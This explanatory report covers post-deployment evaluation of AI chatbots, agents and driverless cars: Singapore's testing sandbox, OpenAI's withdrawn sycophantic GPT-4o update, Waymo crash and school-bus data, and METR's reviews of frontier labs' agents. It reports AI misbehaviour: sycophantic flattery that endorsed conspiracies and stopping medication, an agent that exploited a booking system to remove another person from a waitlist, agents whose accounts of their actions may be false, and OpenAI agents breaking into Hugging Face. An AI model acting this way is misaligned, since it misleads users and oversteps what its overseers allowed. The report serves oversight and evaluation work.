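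Almost all the applications were live, but the tests did not use live production data. The airport's testers worked on a copy of the chatbot, and Resaro used only synthetic data because no real client records were available. Such tests can reveal faults in an application but not how often real users encounter them.

The published case studies describe methods in detail but give few results. The one on the insurer, which is anonymous, is more open about failures than those on the hospital, the bank and the airport. Confidentiality probably made it easier to recruit companies, and it didn't prevent them from repairing faults. But it kept customers from learning how often an application failed, and outsiders from checking whether a company had acted on a bad result.

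The airport planned to measure its chatbot, improve it and measure it again, which is better than a single test. The airport's other tester, PRISM Eval, sent about 27,000 hostile prompts and measured how many steps it took to provoke a harmful answer. However, the industry had no accepted pass mark for public chatbots.

The pilot also left little ongoing monitoring in place. The hospital's platform could not run SoftServe's code automatically, so checking every new report would have required substantial integration work or extra steps for the doctors.

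### From the pilot to standing guidance

In July 2025 IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. They extended it to cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes an application ignore its instructions (Siew, 2025, *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections*). Companies and testers now choose each other through commercial discussions and have three months to finish the testing and a case study for publication (AI Verify Foundation, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*).

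By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications (AI Verify Foundation, *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*, 2026). The total apparently includes the pilot's 17, since the latest cohort had 13 pairs. Changi General Hospital returned with a different application, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and doses. Another pair tested a chatbot that gives emotional support to children and young people, for whom a wrong answer could be serious.

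IMDA published version 1.0 of its starter kit in January 2026. The kit covers inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts, and lets each organisation set its own pass mark. That is reasonable, because a medical application needs to be more accurate than a shop's chatbot, but it allows a company to choose a standard it already meets. IMDA calls monitoring after release essential, but the kit is mainly about testing before release.

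In its guidance of July 2026, Singapore's AI Safety Institute goes further on both points. It recommends that evaluators accept no instances of some failures, whatever the overall score, and have each one repaired and retested. For other failures, they can compare the application with its previous version, with people doing the same job, or with similar systems. The parcel company might tolerate no disclosure of another customer's address, but require only that the chatbot's refund answers be at least as accurate as its call centre's. The tests used before release can then be repeated during use, with a schedule and escalation triggers that the company sets in advance.

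The guidance also recommends reproducing the conditions of real use, including the application's memory, filters and connections to other software, while isolating the test from live systems. Evaluators should check what an agent did and whether its account of its actions is true. If the agent has a fixed procedure, they should check that it followed the right steps in the right order. That check would penalise harmless differences in an agent free to choose its own method, so it makes more sense to check whether such an agent reached the right milestones and left the records in the correct state.

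In October 2026 IMDA issued a separate starter kit for agents. Its four steps are to identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). On the same day IMDA named the first five testing firms to receive the foundation's new one-year accreditation. All five had taken part in the pilot.

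At the launch, IMDA's chief executive cited an incident that shows why the logs matter. An agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have counted this as a success.

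## Informal testing and user reports: the ChatGPT update withdrawn in 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default language model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made ChatGPT sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly seeks human approval, for example by flattering people or agreeing with them too readily. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) reports that users complained that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication.

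The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with real users. The only warning before release came informally from some of the company's expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

### The checks before release

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trained the model and what each check covered. The software developer Willison (2025) called the shorter account "relatively thin" but compared the longer one to a good postmortem of a service outage.

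During training, the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to produce responses like the high-scoring ones. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

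| Check | What it covered | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed datasets | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | None of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on matters such as suicide and health | Passed, since a failure blocks release | A person seeking reassurance is not a malicious user |
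| Expert trial use | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off | Nobody named sycophancy, and the other results were good |
| A/B test, which compares versions among a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it | People often like being agreed with |

The A/B test could not have caught the problem, however many people took part. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then judged it by counting thumbs-ups, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well at both stages. This is another example of Goodhart's law, like the parcel company that reduces requests for a human by hiding the button. The ratings also recorded only immediate reactions. If ChatGPT praises a bad business plan, the user may give the response a thumbs-up that day and lose money on the plan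 months later.

The safety tests included questions about health, so it is harder to see why they missed advice about medication. OpenAI doesn't explain this, but it says more generally that its automated tests were not broad or deep enough, and that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

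OpenAI wrote that it had been watching usage and internal signals, including user feedback, so its accounts don't show how much the public complaints mattered. Dai and colleagues think the complaints were essential. They suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter (now X) roughly pooled the complaints and showed that many people had the same problem. They also think luck played a part, because sycophancy affected nearly everyone and made for funny or alarming screenshots. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. A single screenshot can't show that kind of harm, and those reports led to no comparably decisive action.

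OpenAI both built and operated ChatGPT, so no separate operator reviewed the update between OpenAI's tests and the release. A hospital can run a new sepsis alert silently before any doctor sees it, as Mass General Brigham did. ChatGPT's users got the new model without an announcement, because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle. A separate operator could have kept the old version while it looked into the testers' doubts, though it might also have missed the problem, especially if it had judged the model by customer satisfaction. But because OpenAI ran ChatGPT itself, it could restore the old model for everyone in about a day.

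### How much weight to give a tester's doubt

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' vague impression that something was off should outweigh good test results. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call". The decision looks worse in hindsight than it probably did at the time. The testers had mostly been concerned about tone and style, and their impression did not show what was wrong or how serious it was. But OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so it already had a possible explanation.

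Whether such a doubt should stop a release depends on how often testers have doubts. Their unease about this update was strong evidence of a problem if they felt it about no other update, but weak evidence if they felt it about nearly every one. OpenAI doesn't report how often they felt it. Over time, a company could learn how much weight to give its testers' doubts by recording them along with what happened after each release.

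Testers' doubts can also be a reason to run another test. Suppose OpenAI had collected the conversations that bothered its testers and written 200 similar messages in which a user describes a bad plan. If the old model had endorsed 10% of the plans and the new one 30%, the 20-percentage-point gap would have had a margin of error of about 8 points. Writing the messages for this formal test would probably have taken days. Informal testers can notice a failure that nobody has yet thought to measure, and a formal test can then establish how common it is.

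### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to offer volunteers an early trial in some cases, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The promise to block releases is the most important, but OpenAI did not specify how strong a tester's objection must be to block one, or who can overrule it. As with the British police forces, the organisation that wants to use the system still decides what to do about a bad result.

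OpenAI applied some of these changes in later releases. In October 2025 it introduced test sets for emotional reliance and mental health, in which a language model judges whether ChatGPT's answers break the company's policies. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's model in August 2026, it published safety results for the update. It ran those tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for the vast majority of use.

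OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with a major new model, describes tests built from difficult real conversations in which earlier models had responded poorly. The results therefore don't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. One of the tests covers emotional reliance for users under 18, and the new model did better on it than its predecessor. OpenAI continues to monitor the categories in its safety tests after release.

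Tests built from past failures are good at preventing those failures from recurring, but they may miss new, unexpected ones. Monitoring can catch some of these. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, after automated systems flagged more of its content than usual.

GPT-4o remained sycophantic after OpenAI withdrew the April update. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when it was removed from ChatGPT in February 2026.

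### What Reddit posts could have shown

User reports might have alerted OpenAI to the danger earlier. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The share of posts about using it for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began to rise around when OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024.

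The researchers then tested a monitoring method that reads posts in the order they appeared and raises an alert when a topic becomes significantly more common. It would have raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, six months before the sycophantic update. OpenAI could have learned from the alert that more people were confiding in ChatGPT, which would have been a good reason to write a test for sycophancy. The alert could not have revealed the fault itself, because the updated model did not exist yet.

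However, the researchers chose to track therapy when they already knew it would matter. A topic covering gratitude towards ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, and it isn't obvious that anyone would have considered that alert important. When the researchers used the topics their software had identified in early 2023, the method raised no alert about therapy.

Posts are also poor evidence of how many people a problem affects. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and people tend to post about what is new or what they feel strongly about. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, whose replies were colder. Over the following week, at least 406 of 1,332 complaints on the forum (30%) involved emotional engagement with ChatGPT. A study by OpenAI's economics team found that only 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT concerned companionship or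 social and emotional issues. Both figures can be right, because a small share of use can produce a large share of complaints.

User reports are also limited because people who enjoy constant agreement are unlikely to report it as a fault. In 552 posts from the same week in August, people complained about losing GPT-4o or about their lack of control over the change. These complaints favoured keeping a sycophantic model, although complaints in April had helped to remove a sycophantic update.

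### Pooling individual reports

Dai and colleagues propose a more systematic approach called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report bad experiences, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action, such as a return to an earlier version. The researchers know of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI, but US health agencies have long run one for vaccines, looking for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, but nobody in this process has to check whether many customers have the same problem.

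Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for one kind of pattern, in which a system harms one group more than others. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system. The two are related as follows:

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting rate

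The group's relative risk is its rate of problems divided by the average rate. Its relative reporting rate is the number of reports it makes per problem, divided by the average number.

In an invented example, the parcel company adds a button for reporting wrong answers. Customers who write in Spanish are 10% of the chatbot's users, but they send 40 of the first 200 reports, or 20%. If they are as likely as other users to report a problem, they have problems at twice the average rate. If the company assumes they are at most 1.25 times as likely to report one, it can still conclude that their rate is at least 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 times the average.

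The company also has to rule out chance. Allowing for the factor of 1.25, it wants an alarm only if the Spanish speakers' underlying share of reports is above 12.5%. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable if the company checks the results every day, because each check could raise a false alarm. Dai and colleagues therefore use tests that remain valid however often the company checks.

One of these works like a series of bets against the claim that the share is 12.5% or less. The company starts with an imaginary pot of $1 and stakes half of it on each report. A report from a Spanish speaker multiplies the pot by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.125) = 1.4375, and any other report multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.9375. If the claim is true, the pot does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. After the 200 reports it stands at:

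1.4375⁴⁰ × 0.9375¹⁶⁰ ≈ $66

This is above $20, so the company gets an alarm. The example uses a fixed stake for simplicity, but the researchers adjust the stake as reports arrive. If the company were watching ten groups at once, it would have to wait for $200 to keep the same overall risk of a false alarm. At the same rate of growth, that would take about 250 reports.

The researchers tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They entered them in their original order and looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of reports. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk. As with the Reddit posts, the researchers already knew which problem to look for.

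This test would not have caught the sycophantic update. The update affected nearly all users, so no group would necessarily have sent more than its share of reports. To detect a fault like that, an administrator would have to compare the number or content of reports before and after a release.

### Under-reporting, organised complaints and unknown usage

Under-reporting can hide a real problem. If the parcel company labels its button only in English, Spanish speakers might report half as readily as other customers. They could then have twice the average rate of problems and still send only 10% of the reports, so the company would get no alarm. Dai and colleagues accept that nobody can work out reporting rates from the reports alone. They instead state an assumption about those rates and ask whether it is plausible. If a group sends twice its expected share of reports, for example, anyone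 who dismisses the alarm has to believe that its members report twice as readily as average. This reasoning is a good defence of an alarm but doesn't help when there is none, so the company would still need to check a random sample of answers in each language.

Making reporting easier would help, but users should not have to act as unpaid testers, and Rao and colleagues list the burden on users among the open questions in monitoring.

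Organised complaints can cause the opposite error. If a campaign produced 20 of the 40 reports from Spanish speakers, the other 20 would be only 11% of the remaining 180, close to the group's share of users. In their 2026 proposal, Dai and colleagues call such manipulation a serious concern and compare it to "review bombing", in which people flood a product with hostile reviews. They reply that only a working scheme can show how bad the problem is, and that the scheme's design can reduce it, for instance by having the administrator verify some reports. Verifying reports is fairer than discarding organised complaints, since people whom a system has harmed may also organise.

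The researchers have some evidence that the method can work even when reports are unrepresentative. They simulated complaints from people refused mortgages by three large US lenders, and looked for groups whose members were often refused despite manageable debts. Even when the applicants with the weakest finances were the most likely to complain, the betting test at its most sensitive setting flagged groups whose true risk averaged 1.65 times the norm. But the simulated complaints followed fixed rules, and real campaigners could change their tactics.

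The calculation also depends on knowing who uses the system. If Spanish speakers were 20% of the chatbot's users, their 20% of the reports would be unremarkable. The researchers reply that an administrator can estimate these shares and that the test can be adapted if they change. In the vaccine study they had no figures for age and sex combined, so they multiplied the share for each age group by the share for each sex. This was reasonable because the government counts vaccinations. Outsiders have much less information about ChatGPT's users, because OpenAI holds the usage data. Missing mileage figures cause a similar difficulty with crash reports about driverless cars.

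The usefulness of user reports depends partly on who collects them. OpenAI could compare reports with usage data and withdraw a faulty update, but it could also keep the findings private. A charity could publish its findings, but it would lack the usage data and could not change the system. A hospital that collects its doctors' reports about a note-taking tool is better placed than the charity, because it knows who uses the tool and can change how they use it or press the supplier to fix it. Individual ChatGPT users have no such operator to collect their reports.

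## Crash reports and mileage as evidence about driverless cars

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report their crashes to the government, so researchers don't have to rely on complaints from users. But the companies don't have to report how far the cars drove, so researchers can't calculate crash rates from these reports alone. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and carries passengers in cars with no human driver. Waymo both develops and operates its driving system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

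### Takeover reports and crash reports

California required companies testing automated cars on public roads to report their test mileage and each "disengagement", when the automated system stopped driving and a human took over. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why these reports can't be used to rank companies by safety. Each company chooses its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy. One that tests on difficult streets and tells its drivers to take over early will report more disengagements than one that tests on quiet roads, even if its software is better. The reports also omit private-road tests and simulations, and different rules apply once a company moves from testing to regular service. The reports are useful for tracking how one company's tests are going. California has since adopted broader reporting rules, which also makes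 it harder to compare results over time.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required crash reports since June 2021 for driverless cars and for cars with driver assistance, in which a human must keep watching the road. The main purpose was to track defects and enforce recalls, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by motor insurers. A few reports of the same fault can be enough to start an investigation. Using the reports to compare companies is harder, because early reports may be incomplete, several may describe the same crash, and some companies learn more about their crashes than others. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (2026), which Espeland presented for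 NHTSA, includes statistics from the reports, but a note on the slides rules out any safety claims.

Before using the crash reports from 2021 to 2024, IIHS researchers removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened. They judged only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police, so if all 736 had been compared with police records of human crashes, the cars' crash count would have been more than four times as high as it should have been. Until NHTSA changed its rules in 2025, scraping a car's underside on the way into a parking lot counted as a crash.

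### Why a count needs miles and a place

Suppose two companies run driverless taxis, one in Phoenix and one in San Francisco. The crashes and miles in the table are invented, but the crash rates for human drivers are Waymo's estimates for the areas where it operates.

| | Company A, Phoenix | Company B, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 30 | 15 |
| Miles driven | 20 million | 5 million |
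| Injury crashes per million miles | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Human rate in the same areas | 1.95 | 6.71 |
| Compared with human drivers | 23% lower | 55% lower |

Company B looks safer by the number of crashes, with half as many as Company A, but it had more crashes per mile. However, Company B drives in San Francisco, where the streets are much more dangerous for everyone, and it looks safer again when each company is compared with local human drivers. The number of crashes alone can still help a regulator look for defects, because 30 crashes of the same kind need an explanation however far the cars drove.

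Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless taxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the rate for crashed vehicles. If an evaluator used the rate for crashes instead, a fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would appear to crash over 70% more often.

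### What a record of no fatal crashes can prove

Fatal crashes are so rare that a company may drive a long way without one, even if its cars are no safer than human drivers. If the chance of a fatal crash is p per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

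If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5%. By the same rule, 50 test prompts without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6%.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate for human drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Using a simplified rate of one per 100 million, a company would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars are no worse. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles. Waymo published a study of 7.14 million miles in 2023. Even with no fatal crashes, that mileage would have been compatible with a rate 42 times the human one.

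By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, still short of 300 million. Waymo accepts that this is too few for a separate result on deaths, so it groups deaths with serious injuries. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but a company that keeps updating its software may never drive 300 million miles on one version.

### Waymo's study of 271 million miles

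Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. Waymo regularly updates a study that compares its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the update covering the period to June 2026 was the first in which Waymo expressed its results as crashes avoided. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo published.

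| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts the crashes it has reported to NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and official mileage from the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of them are never reported to the police.

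That last step favours Waymo, but without it Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would still be 74% lower than the human rate, which would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56. The reduction is greatest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. It is much smaller for front-to-rear collisions (88 against 169), perhaps because careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind.

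The figure for serious injuries is less certain than the others because it rests on only three crashes. Waymo takes the severity from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would reduce the difference from 95% to 90%, which would still be a large improvement.

Critics object that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted people, so a careful driver might learn little from it. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It can partly answer a related objection, that the average includes old cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for people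 driving recent models. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo.

A taxi with nobody in it has fewer people to injure, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbags fell by the same 82%. The study's limited scope is a more serious problem. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' criticism that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The study also includes no appreciable snow and doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It supports the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on these cities' streets, but provides little evidence about their safety on snowy highways.

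### Whether outsiders can check it

Waymo carried out the study of its own cars. Journals have published peer-reviewed studies using the method, first covering 7.14 million miles and then 56.7 million. Waymo lets anyone download the mileage for each location and the identification number of every crash report. Researchers can therefore look up each crash in NHTSA's public data and recalculate the rates using different definitions, but nobody outside Waymo can check the mileage.

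The IIHS study of July 2026 is the best outside check so far. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, judged for themselves which crashes a person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The driverless rate is 68% lower, with a margin of error from about 60% to 76% because the count is only 64 crashes. The researchers found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, nearly the same as Waymo's latest figure.

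The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own study shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different things, because many crashes reported to the police injure nobody, and Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark for the streets it uses most. Even so, quoting only one of the figures would give a misleading picture of how well the cars do there.

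IIHS has no stake in Waymo's business, but Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for studies of this kind, and IIHS had to use Waymo's mileage figures. It could not calculate a crash rate for the other companies. It counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a former competitor, but could not tell whether that was a lot for the distance they drove.

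*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types for every company that reports to NHTSA. In Waymo's figures, for example, intersection crashes make up 39% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but only 8% of Waymo's own. This suggests that Waymo's cars are relatively good at intersections. But the share would also be lower if the cars were no safer than human drivers at intersections and had more of every other kind of crash, so the method can't show whether a company's cars are safer overall.

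### Compliance data mistaken for evaluation

Lin and colleagues argue that people often treat data gathered for compliance or monitoring as if it had been collected to compare systems. A company can report every crash accurately and still give the public no sound basis for saying whether its cars are safer than another company's. Lin and colleagues describe four ways the evidence can fail to match the claim, and propose an "evaluation contract" that states the necessary assumptions in advance. The examples in the table apply their argument to driverless cars.

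| Mismatch | Example | What the contract should state |
|---|---|---|
| Construct: the event measured is not the ability claimed | Few takeovers, because the test drivers were slow to intervene | The ability in question, and why the measure represents it |
| Exposure: the opportunities for failure differ | More crashes, because the fleet drove further | The miles or encounters over which to count |
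| Domain: the conditions differ | Results from dry city streets applied to snowy highways | The places and conditions that the claim covers |
| Capture and governance: the people who record the events or choose the comparison affect the result | One fleet's sensors detect scrapes that another company never hears about | How the company records events, who has access to the data, who chose the comparison and how independent the evaluator is |

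The contract is a written specification that nobody has to sign. An evaluator would start with the decision somebody needs to make, work out what evidence it requires, and arrange to collect that evidence before the system goes into use, because some information can't be recovered later. If a company never recorded how often its cars encountered a stopped school bus, it can't later calculate what fraction of the time they failed to wait.

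This is a position paper with one case study, so it doesn't establish how common the mistake is or whether written contracts would reduce it. An operator could also fill in every part of a contract and still choose a comparison that favors its product, though readers would at least know which comparison it had chosen. Waymo's study already meets much of the specification, while a crash count alone meets almost none of it.

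The people with the best access to the evidence are often the least independent. Waymo knows its mileage, has sensor recordings of its crashes and understands its software, but it also sells the rides. An outsider who has only NHTSA's reports has less reason to favour the company but far less evidence. Lin and colleagues recommend open methods, independent replication, outside audits and controlled access to data. They don't want to exclude operators, since that would often make rigorous evaluation impossible.

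The most obvious remedy is to make every driverless car company report its mileage along with its crashes. Waymo's voluntary disclosure made the IIHS study possible, but a company with a bad record has good reason not to disclose its data. IIHS's president, David Harkey, warned that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

### A school district's bus cameras

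In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, were driving past school buses that were displaying their stop signals. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped. Crash statistics could not have revealed the violations because nobody crashed. The Austin Independent School District, which neither built nor ran the cars, had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who passed illegally, according to School Transportation News.

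Austin's school district searched its recordings after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, says none of its bus drivers had reported a problem (Fox 7 Austin, *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The district's cameras had recorded 19 school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles between 19 August and 14 November (Fox 7 Austin, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*). The district was a rare exception to the conflict between access and independence because it owned the evidence and had no interest in Waymo's success.

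Waymo's engineers had also noticed an increase in such events, and found a cause in October. They had designed the cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and some cars then classified themselves as blocking the school bus and drove on. Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

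Community Impact (2025) reported that on 20 November the district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later NHTSA asked whether Waymo would comply and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The recall, which Waymo filed in December, formally recorded a correction the company had already made. Waymo refused to suspend the service and said its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

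The district thought the correction had failed. Its lawyer wrote that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about software updates (Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Those five are weak evidence because they all happened by 14 November, and Waymo was still installing the correction until the 17th. The violations after that date are much stronger evidence. The cameras recorded one on 1 December (Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*) and four more between 11 December and 12 January (Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

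That makes 24, the same as the district's total for mid-January in School Transportation News. Education Week (2026) gives 23. In its recall filing, Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Some of the district's recordings date from August, weeks before Waymo had widely installed the faulty release. So at least some of the violations probably had another cause, which the correction would not have removed.

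The case of 12 January had a different immediate cause. According to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for the bus. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The district's cameras could show that the car broke the law, but explaining why took an official investigation. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of this incident or the others.

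Five human drivers passed the same bus, but neither side had the data to show whether Waymo's cars were worse than people. Pickford said that about 98% of those cited in the autumn did not get a second citation. But Waymo is the registered owner of a whole fleet, so this compares individual drivers with many cars. To support its own claim, Waymo would have to publish how often its cars encountered a stopped bus and how often they passed it, along with the same figures for human drivers.

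In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. The correction therefore did not end the problem, though the rate of incidents may still have fallen. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction, and NHTSA may have counted incidents over a much longer period afterwards.

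Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo says that it has improved its cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a car can pass a bus without being cited, as happened on 22 September 2025 in the first case that Waymo itself traced to the fault.

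## Outside evaluators examine frontier AI companies

The Austin school district could check Waymo's cars because it owned the cameras. Outsiders have no comparable way to check frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. These companies also run AI agents for their own research and programming, so they are operators as well as developers. The records of what the agents do stay on the companies' computers, and an outside evaluator can read them only with the company's permission.

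METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has obtained this permission from several companies. It first became known for testing models' capabilities before release. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that METR no longer considers such tests enough to hold developers to account. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR looked for risks from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend.

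METR documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate how training and use caused the most serious ones. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out those investigations or at least review them.

METR relies on donations and takes no payment from companies for its assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. This use was worth about $400,000 in its August 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents.

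### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI did not know at the time that they were attacking a real company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, to study the agents' behavior.

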